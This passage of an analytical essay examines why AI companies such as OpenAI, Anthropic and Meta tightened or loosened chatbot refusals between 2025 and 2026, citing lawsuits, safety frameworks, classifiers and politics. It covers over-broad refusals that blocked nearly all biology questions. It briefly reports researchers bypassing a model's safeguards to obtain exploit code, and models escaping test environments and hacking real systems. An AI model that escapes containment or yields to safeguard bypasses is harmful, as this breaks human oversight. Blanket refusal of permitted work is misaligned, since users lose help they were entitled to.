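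Some of the work began before the Raine lawsuit. On 4 August OpenAI announced reminders to take breaks and said it was working with more than 90 doctors on how ChatGPT should respond to distress. Press coverage may have encouraged this work, because newspapers had been reporting since June on users whom ChatGPT had drawn into delusions. The August announcement did not include parental controls or a separate policy for teenagers. The lawsuit and its coverage are a much better explanation for those.

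On 18 August the New York Times published a prominent essay by Laura Reiley, whose 29-year-old daughter had confided in ChatGPT before killing herself. There was no lawsuit, and OpenAI announced no new protections in the following week. Eight days after the essay, on the day the Raines sued, it announced several. The comparison is some evidence that the legal threat mattered, although the interval was short and Adam's age and the content of his conversations made his case more shocking.

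Changes at OpenAI's rivals also help test whether lawsuits led to new restrictions. Meta restricted its chatbots for teenagers three or four days after the Raines sued OpenAI, but it also faced a press scandal that month. Google began estimating the ages of some American YouTube viewers about two weeks before the Raine lawsuit. In December 2025 Anthropic, which had faced no comparable lawsuit, described a classifier that detects when a user may be suicidal and shows them where to find help. It also said it was developing a way to detect subtler signs that a user was under 18, the minimum age for Claude.

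So a company did not need to be sued to make such changes. Anthropic's classifier seems more likely to have come from risk assessment, or from watching what happened to OpenAI. The companies that families sued did more to protect teenagers, but they also had more teenage users, since Anthropic officially allows none.

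## Which refusals come from a company's own risk assessment?

Refusals about biological weapons and cyberattacks are a better test than refusals about suicide of whether companies act on their own risk assessments. When AI companies tightened their rules on biology in 2025, there was no public case of anyone building a biological weapon with a chatbot's help, so newspapers had no victim to write about and no family had a reason to sue.

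Most of these refusals come from a safety framework, a document in which a company sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do if a model has them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared these documents in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Companies began publishing them in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined them later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a framework.

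### From a dangerous ability to a blocked question

A framework starts with a capability threshold, which sets what a model must be able to do before the company adds protections. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help someone with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use a known weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches the higher one if it can help a team with expert backing create new weapons far more damaging than COVID-19.

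The company then tests whether the model has reached the threshold. Testers mostly use a version without safeguards, because refusals would hide what the model can do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected partners, describes automated tasks, questioning by outside experts and "uplift trials", which measure how much more people can do with the model than with the tools available in 2023. In one trial, people with biology doctorates tried to write a plan for a catastrophic attack. All their plans had critical flaws, while specialists could consistently produce largely workable ones. Partly for that reason, Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the higher threshold.

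Such tests rarely give a clear answer. A model may pass every written exam in virology and still be of little use to someone who can't keep a cell culture alive. It may also fail because the testers prompted it poorly. Under the policy it followed in 2025, Anthropic had to add protections unless it had established that a model was far enough below the threshold, so uncertainty about a model's abilities led to more refusals.

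If the company decides that protections are necessary, engineers write rules for a classifier, train it on examples and choose how strict to make it. Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that it is more likely to catch the dangerous ones, and calls this the "safety margin".

Suppose a million people each ask one question about biology, and 100 of them want to build a weapon. A narrow refusal rule blocks 90 of the 100 dangerous questions and 1% of the harmless ones, or about 10,000. A broad rule blocks 99 of the dangerous questions but also half of the harmless ones, or about 500,000. The broad rule therefore blocks nine more dangerous questions and about 490,000 more harmless ones, which is worthwhile only if missing a dangerous question is at least 54,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. A stink bomb wouldn't meet that threshold, but a weapon that could kill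 thousands of people may well meet it.

A company can also make each mistake less costly, for example by passing a blocked question to a weaker model instead of declining it.

### Two precautions in 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which were stricter than those on any of its earlier models, although it had not determined that the model needed them. It had concluded that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them, but had warned that a model in the near future might. Anthropic said it acted early because its policy allowed it to err on the side of caution and because it wanted to practise running the protections before they were essential. It said it might relax them if later tests showed that Opus 4 did not need them.

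The new classifiers covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic aimed them at long sequences of instructions for making a weapon, not at single facts that anyone can look up. For example, it did not set out to block the chemical formula for sarin, a nerve agent, though it said the classifiers might do so incidentally. It also acknowledged that they might occasionally block legitimate questions.

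OpenAI took a similar step two months later with ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks for the user by combining the company's research tool with a remote browser and a limited ability to run code. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published on 17 July, the company decided as a precaution to treat the agent as High capability in biology and chemistry and to turn on the matching safeguards, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice. Fortune (2025) reported that this was the first OpenAI product to receive that classification. OpenAI later treated gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in GPT-5, in the same way.

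*Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without proof and for letting outsiders test the agent. A less favourable review, *ChatGPT Agent*, complained that OpenAI had not said whether it had put its High security controls in place. The reviewer also thought the standard was too vague for outsiders to check such a claim. That complaint is more about security than refusals, but much of a company's risk assessment is also hard for outsiders to check.

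Risk assessment is still the best explanation for both decisions. Neither company was responding to a scandal or a lawsuit over biological weapons, and both restricted a whole class of harm instead of one embarrassing answer. The companies may have influenced each other, but their models were also improving at about the same time, so similar tests would have begun to give similarly worrying results. The restrictions also cost the companies fairly little revenue, because few customers cancel a subscription over a chatbot's refusal to help make nerve gas.

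### Anthropic holds back Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and decided not to make it generally available. Its staff had been using an early version since 24 February. In tests, the model could find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and write code to exploit them, without human help. Those skills can help both attackers and the people who repair software. Anthropic therefore offered the model to organisations that maintain important software, on condition that they used it only for cybersecurity. It called this programme Project Glasswing.

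Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of what it found in testing, before the public could misuse it, though hackers had already misused less capable models for cyberattacks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, supported part of what Anthropic found. The institute called the model a step up from earlier ones and found significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks.

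Anthropic's safety framework did not require the restriction. In a footnote, the company wrote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". It also judged that catastrophic risks from the model remained low. The biggest restriction it had placed on a model therefore came from a separate judgement about cyberattacks, and an outsider who looked only for crossed thresholds in the framework would have missed it.

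Anthropic wanted to release models of this kind eventually, and planned to try new safeguards first on a less dangerous Opus model. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, Willison quotes the plan and calls the delay a "reasonable trade-off", though it meant he couldn't use the model.

### Fable 5 passes questions to a weaker model

Nine weeks later, on 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It used the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which went only to the Glasswing partners, but had more safeguards. When a classifier detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy Fable's abilities into a competing model, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic called this a "fallback" and told users whenever it happened.

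Anthropic reported that fallbacks occurred in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes both justified and unjustified fallbacks, and the user still got an answer in each case, so it isn't a rate of false refusals. It also averages in the many people who never ask about science. A biology student would have encountered fallbacks much more often, since Anthropic later said it had launched Fable 5 with "almost all biology queries blocked".

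Anthropic had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but was no longer sure that this was enough. It was worried about well-resourced groups doing dangerous research, and its models had become better at practical science. In one test, its Mythos-class models outperformed programs built for work on proteins at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. The test result led directly to a broader refusal, without a publicised incident.

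The test doesn't explain why the refusal was so broad, since predicting the shell of a virus has little to do with explaining a blood test. Anthropic wrote that its priority was to release Fable safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". Its safety staff may have decided that some biology questions were too dangerous to answer, but the model also refused many harmless ones because Anthropic was in a hurry to launch.

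Anthropic narrowed the block on 7 August. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company rewrote the classifier's rules, asked internal and external experts to comment, and retrained the classifier. In testing, the new version sent about 85% fewer biology questions to the weaker model. Anthropic expected most of the improvement to come in everyday questions about health, education and clinical work.

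Fable continued to pass questions to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, if Anthropic considered them "dual-use", meaning useful for both good and harmful purposes. These included questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so a novelist who asks about foxglove might still get her answer from the weaker model. On its help page for Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, Anthropic also warns people doing routine cybersecurity work to expect high fallback rates.

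Bad press did change one of Fable's restrictions almost immediately. On 10 June, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had walked back a policy that covertly limited the model's usefulness for AI research. Researchers and developers had begun complaining within hours of the launch. The biology block lasted two months, although it must have annoyed many more people. Anthropic may have kept it longer because it was more confident that biology was dangerous, or critics of the AI research policy may have objected mainly to its secrecy.

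### A restriction the government wanted

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to keep foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. It couldn't check users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and obtained a list of software flaws and code that exploited one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this revealed no special danger. The company found that less capable models, including some from its competitors, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit.

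Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method in more than 99% of cases. It admitted that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the report. But if its account is right, then to get its product back it added a refusal that its own risk assessment did not support. The new classifier was also much narrower than the broad block on biology. It targeted the one method in the report, as one would expect when a company responds to somebody else's complaint.

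### The pause in November 2026

By the autumn, Anthropic had decided that its classifiers were not good enough for its next models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) argues that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. He disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of its most advanced new models until it improved its "misuse classifiers", and had already delayed some launches. Johnson (2026) quotes him in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* as explaining that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require.

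The essay also announced a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model, to improve the company's security and the model's behaviour. This decision is separate from the pause on releases, which concerns what members of the public could do with existing models.

Pausing a release has the same effect as refusing every request the public would have made to the new model. In June, Anthropic released Fable with imperfect classifiers, which it made very broad to compensate. In August it defended that choice, saying that holding the model back would have delayed users' access by weeks or months. By November it was willing to accept such a delay. Amodei's explanation, as Johnson quotes it, includes no test results, so the reason for the change is uncertain. A broader classifier may have become impractical, because if dangerous requests look very much like ordinary programming, blocking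 anything suspicious would remove much of what customers pay for.

Criticism from people who work on AI safety may also have influenced Anthropic. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 protesters had gathered outside the company's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Days earlier, a coalition had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay, but the criticism may have affected when he chose to describe these decisions in public. During the summer, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had escaped from test environments, and some had hacked into real systems. Those incidents are a poor explanation for the pause on releases, because the models were acting on their own in tests, whereas misuse classifiers screen what users ask for.

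### Who decides where the threshold is?

Companies write their own thresholds and can rewrite them when a model gets close. Until Anthropic adopted the third version of its policy in February 2026, it had to decide which safety level each model required. It still has to say whether a model has crossed a threshold, but it now puts more weight on an overall judgement of the risk. Outsiders will find it harder to show that a company has broken a promise that depends on such a judgement.

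Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons leaves much room for interpretation. A model reaches it by giving "significant help" to a capable team. Anthropic acknowledged that on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already did so, because they make experts more productive. It did not conclude that the models had crossed the threshold, but said that the wording did not match the danger it had in mind and that it would probably revise the policy.

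Anthropic can reasonably reply that nobody can write a perfect definition years before seeing the model it will apply to, and that a rule treating every useful research assistant as a weapons expert would be absurd. Many of the company's clearest tests had also become too easy for its models, so it had to rely more on opinion. It admitted this, and also that it had discovered some oversights late in the process that could have led it to underestimate the model. It would have had little reason to publish those admissions if it only wanted to look safe.

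Still, no outsider could overrule Anthropic's reading of its own threshold. Risk assessment is therefore a more convincing explanation when a company restricts a profitable model than when it concludes that no restriction is needed.

### Are the warnings a form of advertising?

A company that says its model is too dangerous to release also implies that the model is very powerful. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a sceptic who suspected Anthropic of "planting seeds in the hype garden". Others pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had scores similar to Mythos's on several tests, had been on general release without causing a disaster.

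Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence in June. The research group combined about fifteen tests, mostly of how well a model can exploit a known flaw, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some comparisons in which the two had looked equal used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview or tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

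Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. In May 2026, the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations was 262% above their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so its partners may have found more flaws mainly because they were searching harder. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already examined, and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI still concluded that the model's abilities were not just hype and that a wide release would probably force companies to repair their software much faster.

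Anthropic's warning was therefore largely justified, but it could still be good advertising. Amodei openly describes a strategy in which responsible practices attract recruits, and sometimes customers and favourable coverage, so that rivals feel they have to adopt the same practices. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after Amodei's November announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but if investors reward caution, a delay is less of a sacrifice than it seems.

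A company's motives are easier to judge from what it gives up than from what it announces. A desire for publicity could explain a dramatic statement about Mythos, but it doesn't explain well why Anthropic would block paying customers' questions about biology for two months. But Fortune reported that Anthropic released Fable 5 just over a week after confidentially filing for its share sale, so it had a strong commercial reason not to keep the technology restricted for long.

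### When a promise becomes a legal duty

Safety frameworks began as voluntary promises, but companies can now face penalties for breaking them. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework and follow it, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a Code of Practice describes how they can do this with a written framework. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

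These laws can't easily explain the decision on Claude Opus 4, which came before California passed its bill and before the European duties applied. ChatGPT agent is a less clear case, because OpenAI launched it 16 days before those duties began. In 2026, a company that blocks questions about pathogens to follow its own framework is both managing a risk and obeying the law, and outsiders can't tell which motive mattered more.

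The laws may also encourage companies to promise less, since a regulator can hold them to whatever they write. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for legal purposes. That framework defines catastrophic risk to include incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Keeping the documents separate may allow the company to set ambitious goals in the voluntary policy without risking a penalty each time it falls short.

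Obeying these laws doesn't necessarily protect a company from lawsuits by victims. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that it should not. Amodei thinks AI companies should be responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, but that liability alone is not enough to ensure safety. If a hospital's systems failed in an attack that used an unrestricted model, the hospital's lawyers would ask for the developer's test results. If those results showed that the developer knew what the model could do, the release would be much harder to defend. So once a company has found a danger in testing, its lawyers and safety staff will often want the same refusal.

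## Why do companies loosen refusals?

Companies often change their rules to permit more. Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's block on biology in August 2026, and in 2025 OpenAI twice announced that ChatGPT would take on requests it used to decline. Scandals and lawsuits alone would probably make models refuse more every year, because reporters and courts deal mostly with harmful answers, and few people would sue over a chatbot's refusal to write a story.

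A company may loosen a refusal because customers leave products that are too strict, because politicians see the refusal as biased, or because evidence shows it did little good. These motives can coincide, as they may have at OpenAI in February 2025.

### OpenAI and controversial topics

On 12 February 2025 OpenAI published a version of the Model Spec with a rule headed "No topic is off limits". Under this rule, the model should never avoid a subject only because it is sensitive or controversial. OpenAI reasoned that refusing to discuss a polarising subject is "itself a form of agenda", because silence favours the prevailing view. The model should tell users who ask about Tiananmen Square about the 1989 massacre, and if asked to argue that Stalin was a good leader, it should do so with a reminder that his regime was responsible for millions of deaths.

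The rule lets the model discuss more topics, but OpenAI still told it to decline some requests about them, including requests for bomb instructions, praise for violent extremists and political messages designed to manipulate a particular group. For example, the model could write a speech supporting a candidate, but not a letter aimed at persuading 32-year-old black men to support abortion bans.

In its announcement, OpenAI attributed the update to outside feedback and its own research. It had run pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed the model's behaviour and proposed rules. OpenAI said early findings had directly informed some changes, but it didn't specify which changes, and it admitted the studies did not yet reflect broad opinion.

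The Model Spec also contains a commercial argument. OpenAI gives businesses that build on its models broad freedom to set their own rules, trusting that those who restrict their users too much "will be less competitive in an open market". OpenAI sells ChatGPT in the same kind of market and presumably expects the same to apply to itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* quotes Joanne Jang, who worked on model behaviour at OpenAI, as saying that no single set of standards could please everyone, which is a reason to let customers adjust the rules.

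Others saw a political motive. Donald Trump had returned to the White House three weeks earlier, and according to heise online's *Model Specs*, the new wording suited technology executives who were trying to get close to him. Mark Zuckerberg had just promised more freedom of expression on Meta's social networks. Some of OpenAI's examples also match complaints that conservatives had made about chatbots. In one, the model should answer "Yes" when asked whether it would be acceptable to misgender one person to stop a nuclear war. A year earlier, critics had ridiculed Google's Gemini for its answer to a very similar question, so in this case bad press favoured a more direct answer.

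Politics explains only part of the update. The same document said that OpenAI was exploring how to allow erotica, which conservative politicians had not been asking for. OpenAI had been exploring this since May 2024, before Trump won the election. In March 2026 OpenAI still said it aimed to "maximize user freedom" within safety limits, but Trump was still president, so the policy's survival doesn't show how much politics mattered.

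There is less sign that OpenAI acted on evidence about harm. It published no study showing that the old refusals on controversial topics had been useless. The Model Spec does make a risk-based argument that the model should translate or summarise a passage it would not write itself, because the user already has the text and many other tools could do the same job. That argument is sound, but it doesn't apply when a user asks for a new essay about Stalin.

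### The order against "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an executive order barring "woke" AI from federal contracts. It required the systems that agencies buy to show "ideological neutrality" and "truth seeking", according to Briefly's *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*. The order did not regulate what ChatGPT could tell the public, but it could still affect those answers, because the government is a very large customer and a company may prefer not to maintain a separate model for it.

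Later that year, OpenAI published a test of political bias with about 500 questions, phrased in five ways that ranged across the political spectrum. The order can't have started this work. Eight days before the order, OpenAI announced in *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) that it was developing such tests, and it had already spent several months holding feedback sessions with users and civil society groups from across the political spectrum. The timing still may not have been a coincidence, since conservatives had complained about chatbots for years and OpenAI could have seen the order coming.

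Neutrality doesn't always require fewer refusals, because a chatbot that refuses to discuss abortion with anyone treats both sides equally. Political pressure loosens a refusal policy only when the model refuses one side more often than the other, or when politicians regard refusing to discuss a topic as bias in itself, as OpenAI had in February.

### Meta's conservative adviser

The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025, before he sued Google over its chatbot. According to Legal Reader, he alleged that Meta AI had generated false statements that he was a white nationalist and was arrested on 6 January 2021, the day of the US Capitol riot. Meta settled in August. Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck, Meta settle lawsuit over AI chatbot defamation claim* reports that Starbuck agreed to advise Meta's Product Policy team on reducing political bias and false statements. He declined to say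 whether Meta had paid him.

Defamation law alone would have given Meta a reason to make its chatbot say less about Starbuck, just as it probably led OpenAI to block Brian Hood's name. A court deciding a defamation claim would have had little reason to order Meta to make the chatbot more balanced, but the lawsuit gave Starbuck leverage to negotiate for that change.

Meta had other reasons to agree. Earlier in April, before Starbuck sued, it wrote that AI systems historically leaned left on contentious subjects and that it wanted its models to "articulate both sides", according to Libertarian Guide's *AI Libel Suit by Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Against Meta Settles*, which republished a Wall Street Journal report. *Meta makes conservative activist an AI bias advisor following lawsuit* connects the appointment with Trump's executive order and notes that Meta had paid $25 million that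 year to settle Trump's lawsuit over his suspended accounts. Meta was already moving in this direction, so the lawsuit probably influenced its choice of adviser more than its goals.

It is also unclear whether the appointment led Meta AI to answer anything it had previously declined. In a joint statement, Meta and Starbuck praised "tremendous strides" in accuracy and reducing bias, but both had an interest in describing the settlement as a success. His work on accuracy could even have increased refusals, because the simplest way to avoid false statements about people is to decline to discuss them.

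### OpenAI's plan for adult content

By February 2025 many users and developers had asked OpenAI for a "grown-up mode", but its model still had to decline explicit stories outside a few special contexts. If a user asked for a steamy scene on a train, it could refuse or write a version without explicit detail.

In August 2025, Sam Altman said OpenAI could do things that would "really juice growth or revenue" but conflict with its long-term goals. He was proud that the company had resisted them, giving a "sex bot avatar" as an example, though he admitted, "But sometimes we do get tempted" (Fortune, 2025).

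On 14 October, seven weeks after the Raine family sued OpenAI over their son's suicide, Altman announced that the company would relax most of its recent restrictions and allow "erotica for verified adults" from December. He wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, which had made it "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems". He said the company had since mitigated the serious problems and had new tools, according to Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025).

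This is an unusually direct admission that a safety measure had a downside for other users. OpenAI's estimate implies that a restriction on everyone would have affected more than 600 other people for each user who showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. More users were probably at risk, since not everyone at risk shows explicit signs, but most people would still have gained nothing from the restriction.

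Altman also had some evidence that the danger had fallen, since OpenAI had just improved how ChatGPT answered people in distress. That could justify relaxing some restrictions OpenAI had introduced for mental health reasons, but it is weak support for allowing erotica, which raises different problems, such as emotional dependence and access by children.

The commercial motive was easier to see, since OpenAI was losing money. Zilan Qian, a researcher at Oxford, told the Associated Press that erotic content would bring it "quick money". *Dating chatbot expert* (O'Brien, 2025) reports her count of about 29 million active users for chatbots designed for romance or sex. *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'* (Nolan, 2025) notes that rivals such as xAI had already introduced more explicit chatbots. Altman denied that OpenAI was trying to maximise usage and said it was "not the elected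 moral police of the world".

Politicians were pressing OpenAI to be more restrictive. Sherwood News reports that Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, mocked the idea that ChatGPT had been restrictive, given accusations that it encouraged children to kill themselves. He was also circulating a draft bill to ban AI companions for minors. Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's *OpenAI Announces "Erotica" for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025) points out that Altman's post came less than 24 hours after California's governor vetoed a bill to protect children from companion chatbots. The veto may have made the announcement easier, but OpenAI had been considering adult content for more than a year.

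OpenAI promised to permit more even though it faced a wrongful death lawsuit, a federal inquiry and hostile senators. Someone who considered only scandal and liability would not have predicted this announcement.

### Why the plan stalled

OpenAI missed its December date and then postponed the launch again. Android Authority's *OpenAI has some bad news for ChatGPT's horniest users* (2026) reported on 9 March that the company wanted to work on more important things first, such as making the model more intelligent. On 26 March OpenAI put the plan on hold indefinitely.

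Several groups had objected by then. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that advisers feared users would form unhealthy attachments, and one warned of a "sexy suicide coach". Engineers found that models trained on sexual material also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which were hard to filter out. Some employees doubted that the project suited a company whose mission is to benefit humanity.

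The age-prediction system also misjudged roughly one user in ten. If 100 of 1,000 users were under 18 and the system misjudged a tenth of each group, it would let 10 teenagers in and shut 90 adults out. OpenAI could ask the adults to prove their age, but the teenagers would have no reason to report the mistake.

Investors may have had the most influence. Some asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". MediaPost's *OpenAI Moves Into Erotica, Behind Age-Gated ChatGPT* puts the share of ChatGPT messages about relationships and personal reflection at 1.9%, which suggests that few people used it for companionship. But this figure is a poor measure of demand for erotica, because people soon stop asking for what a chatbot won't write.

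OpenAI said it would first do long-term research on how explicit chats and emotional attachment affect people. *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot (2026)* reports that the company had nothing to add when asked for comment. If OpenAI needed that research to make a decision in March, it had even less basis for promising a launch date the previous October.

According to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a Brazilian newspaper article, OpenAI had neither set a date for its plan to allow erotica in ChatGPT nor cancelled it as of September 2026, and ChatGPT could still refuse requests for explicit material. The October announcement therefore should not be counted as a loosened refusal, at least for erotica.

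OpenAI continued to separate teenagers from adults, launching a teen version of ChatGPT on 18 August with tighter limits on violence, dangerous activities and sexual content. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, calls this an admission that the company knows how to make its chatbot less harmful and chooses not to for adults. But a rule that protects a 14-year-old may cause false refusals for a 40-year-old, and a company that can tell them apart has less need to apply the teen limits to everyone.

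### Do complaints from users work?

Anthropic's quick retreat from Fable 5's covert limits on AI research is the best evidence that complaints work, because there had been no test result or court action to prompt it. Complaints may also have made narrowing the biology block more urgent, but a better classifier made the change possible.

OpenAI's October announcement also followed complaints. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman says ChatGPT will become friendly again* (2025) links it to feedback that ChatGPT had become less expressive and lost some of its charm. Those users objected to its personality as well as its refusals, so it is hard to tell how much the refusals alone mattered.

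A story about Google is much less certain. *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (The AI Downside, 2026) reports that an update in late August 2026 made the Gemini app refuse harmless fiction and even a question about converting a document. Citing the app-tracking site MWM, it adds that Gemini's rating in Google's app store fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars.

If the rating were a simple average of all reviews, the fall would require new one-star reviews equal to 28% of all the earlier ones within about two weeks. That is implausible for such a popular app, so the rating, if reported correctly, must depend mostly on recent reviews. The article, dated 8 September, also gives two dates for a user's safety report: 9 August, before the update, and 9 September, after the article's own date. Until a better source confirms the story, it shows only that some users were annoyed. The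 article does not report that Google relaxed the filters in response.

### Competition can favour strictness too

Harmful answers expose a company to scandals and lawsuits, but refusing harmless requests drives customers away. Competition is therefore a fourth pressure, though it doesn't always favour answering. It helps explain why OpenAI announced looser rules in the middle of a legal crisis, and why companies rarely respond to a scandal by refusing everything for long.

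Business customers and investors may prefer a cautious product. CSET's *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) summarises an Axios article that connected OpenAI's retreat from erotica with its shift towards business tools as competition intensified. A bank choosing a chatbot for its staff has no use for erotica and might buy from another company to avoid it.

Other companies can also make it expensive to be permissive. Civitai, a platform for AI-generated art, allowed sexual content from the start because it attracted users. In 2025 it blocked fake images of real people under pressure from credit card processors and a new law against non-consensual images, and engagement dropped. Civitai accepted the drop, presumably because losing card payments would have been worse.

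Competition limits the effect of the other pressures mainly where many paying customers want the answer. Programmers whose work a classifier interrupts can switch to a rival the same day, and the company will notice them leaving. Anthropic loses almost no business by refusing to recite a poem from 1930.

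## Why did OpenAI restrict answers about weapons and past attacks in October 2026?

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would tell everyone less about past mass attacks and tell teenagers less about weapons. By then, reporters had spent eight months examining how the company handled violent users, and dozens of people affected by two shootings had sued it. Its own staff had been reviewing conversations about violence since at least June 2025. Because the press coverage, the lawsuits and the internal reviews all concerned violence, it is hard to tell from timing, scope and paper trail which of them led to the change.

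### From a banned account to a new rule

The first shooting took place at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI found an account that it believed belonged to the suspect and told the police, according to a company statement quoted by the magazine Mother Jones (2026). Chat logs the magazine obtained show that he had been lonely and suicidal for months. Less than three minutes before he opened fire, ChatGPT answered a practical question from him about his gun.

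In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a different user, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Over several days she had described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed her messages, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI banned her account but decided that her activity did not show a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". She opened a second account, which the company found only after the police had named her.

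On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five pupils and a member of staff at the local secondary school, and then herself. The Journal's report on the staff debate appeared about ten days later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported on 21 February that OpenAI had confirmed banning her without telling the police.

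Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, called OpenAI to a meeting in Ottawa on 24 February. He and the other ministers there said afterwards that they were "disappointed". Two days later the company sent him a letter promising several changes. In April Sam Altman told the town he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not alerted the police (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). The same month, the families of seven victims sued Altman and the company, and on 28 April OpenAI published a statement on how it deals with violence.

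Families of the Florida victims sued OpenAI in May, and by then Florida had also opened a criminal investigation into the company. On 2 September, people who had been at the Tumbler Ridge school, including pupils, teachers and a principal, filed thirty more complaints. Eight US states sued on 14 October, and OpenAI introduced the new limits 16 days later.

### What OpenAI restricted

OpenAI says some of the limits apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking", as quoted in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026). Under these limits, ChatGPT will withhold some information about earlier mass attacks and the attackers, including facts available on other websites. It will not reconstruct an attack, including by describing the attacker's weapons and equipment or how he obtained them. It will also avoid detailed comparisons of how much harm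 different attacks caused. People can still ask how an attack affected its victims and how to recognise warning signs.

Under OpenAI's new rule, ChatGPT will not give teenagers practical information about weapons or security systems that someone could misuse, even when the question looks harmless, such as when a 16-year-old on a rifle team asks how to clear a jam. OpenAI's rules already prohibited helping anyone plan violence and limited help that could lead a teenager to a weapon, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards* (2026).

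A third set of limits depends on what the user has been writing. If recent chats contain warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will be more cautious with information that could be misused. If someone seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming another person, ChatGPT will be able to end the chat, and OpenAI may temporarily suspend the account after several such chats. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that OpenAI did not define the warning signs. A novelist who spends three months on a thriller about a sniper therefore can't know in advance whether ChatGPT will treat her as fixated on violence.

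OpenAI announced all this before it was ready, saying that the safeguards would start to reach users "in the next few weeks".

### Telling the police is a separate decision

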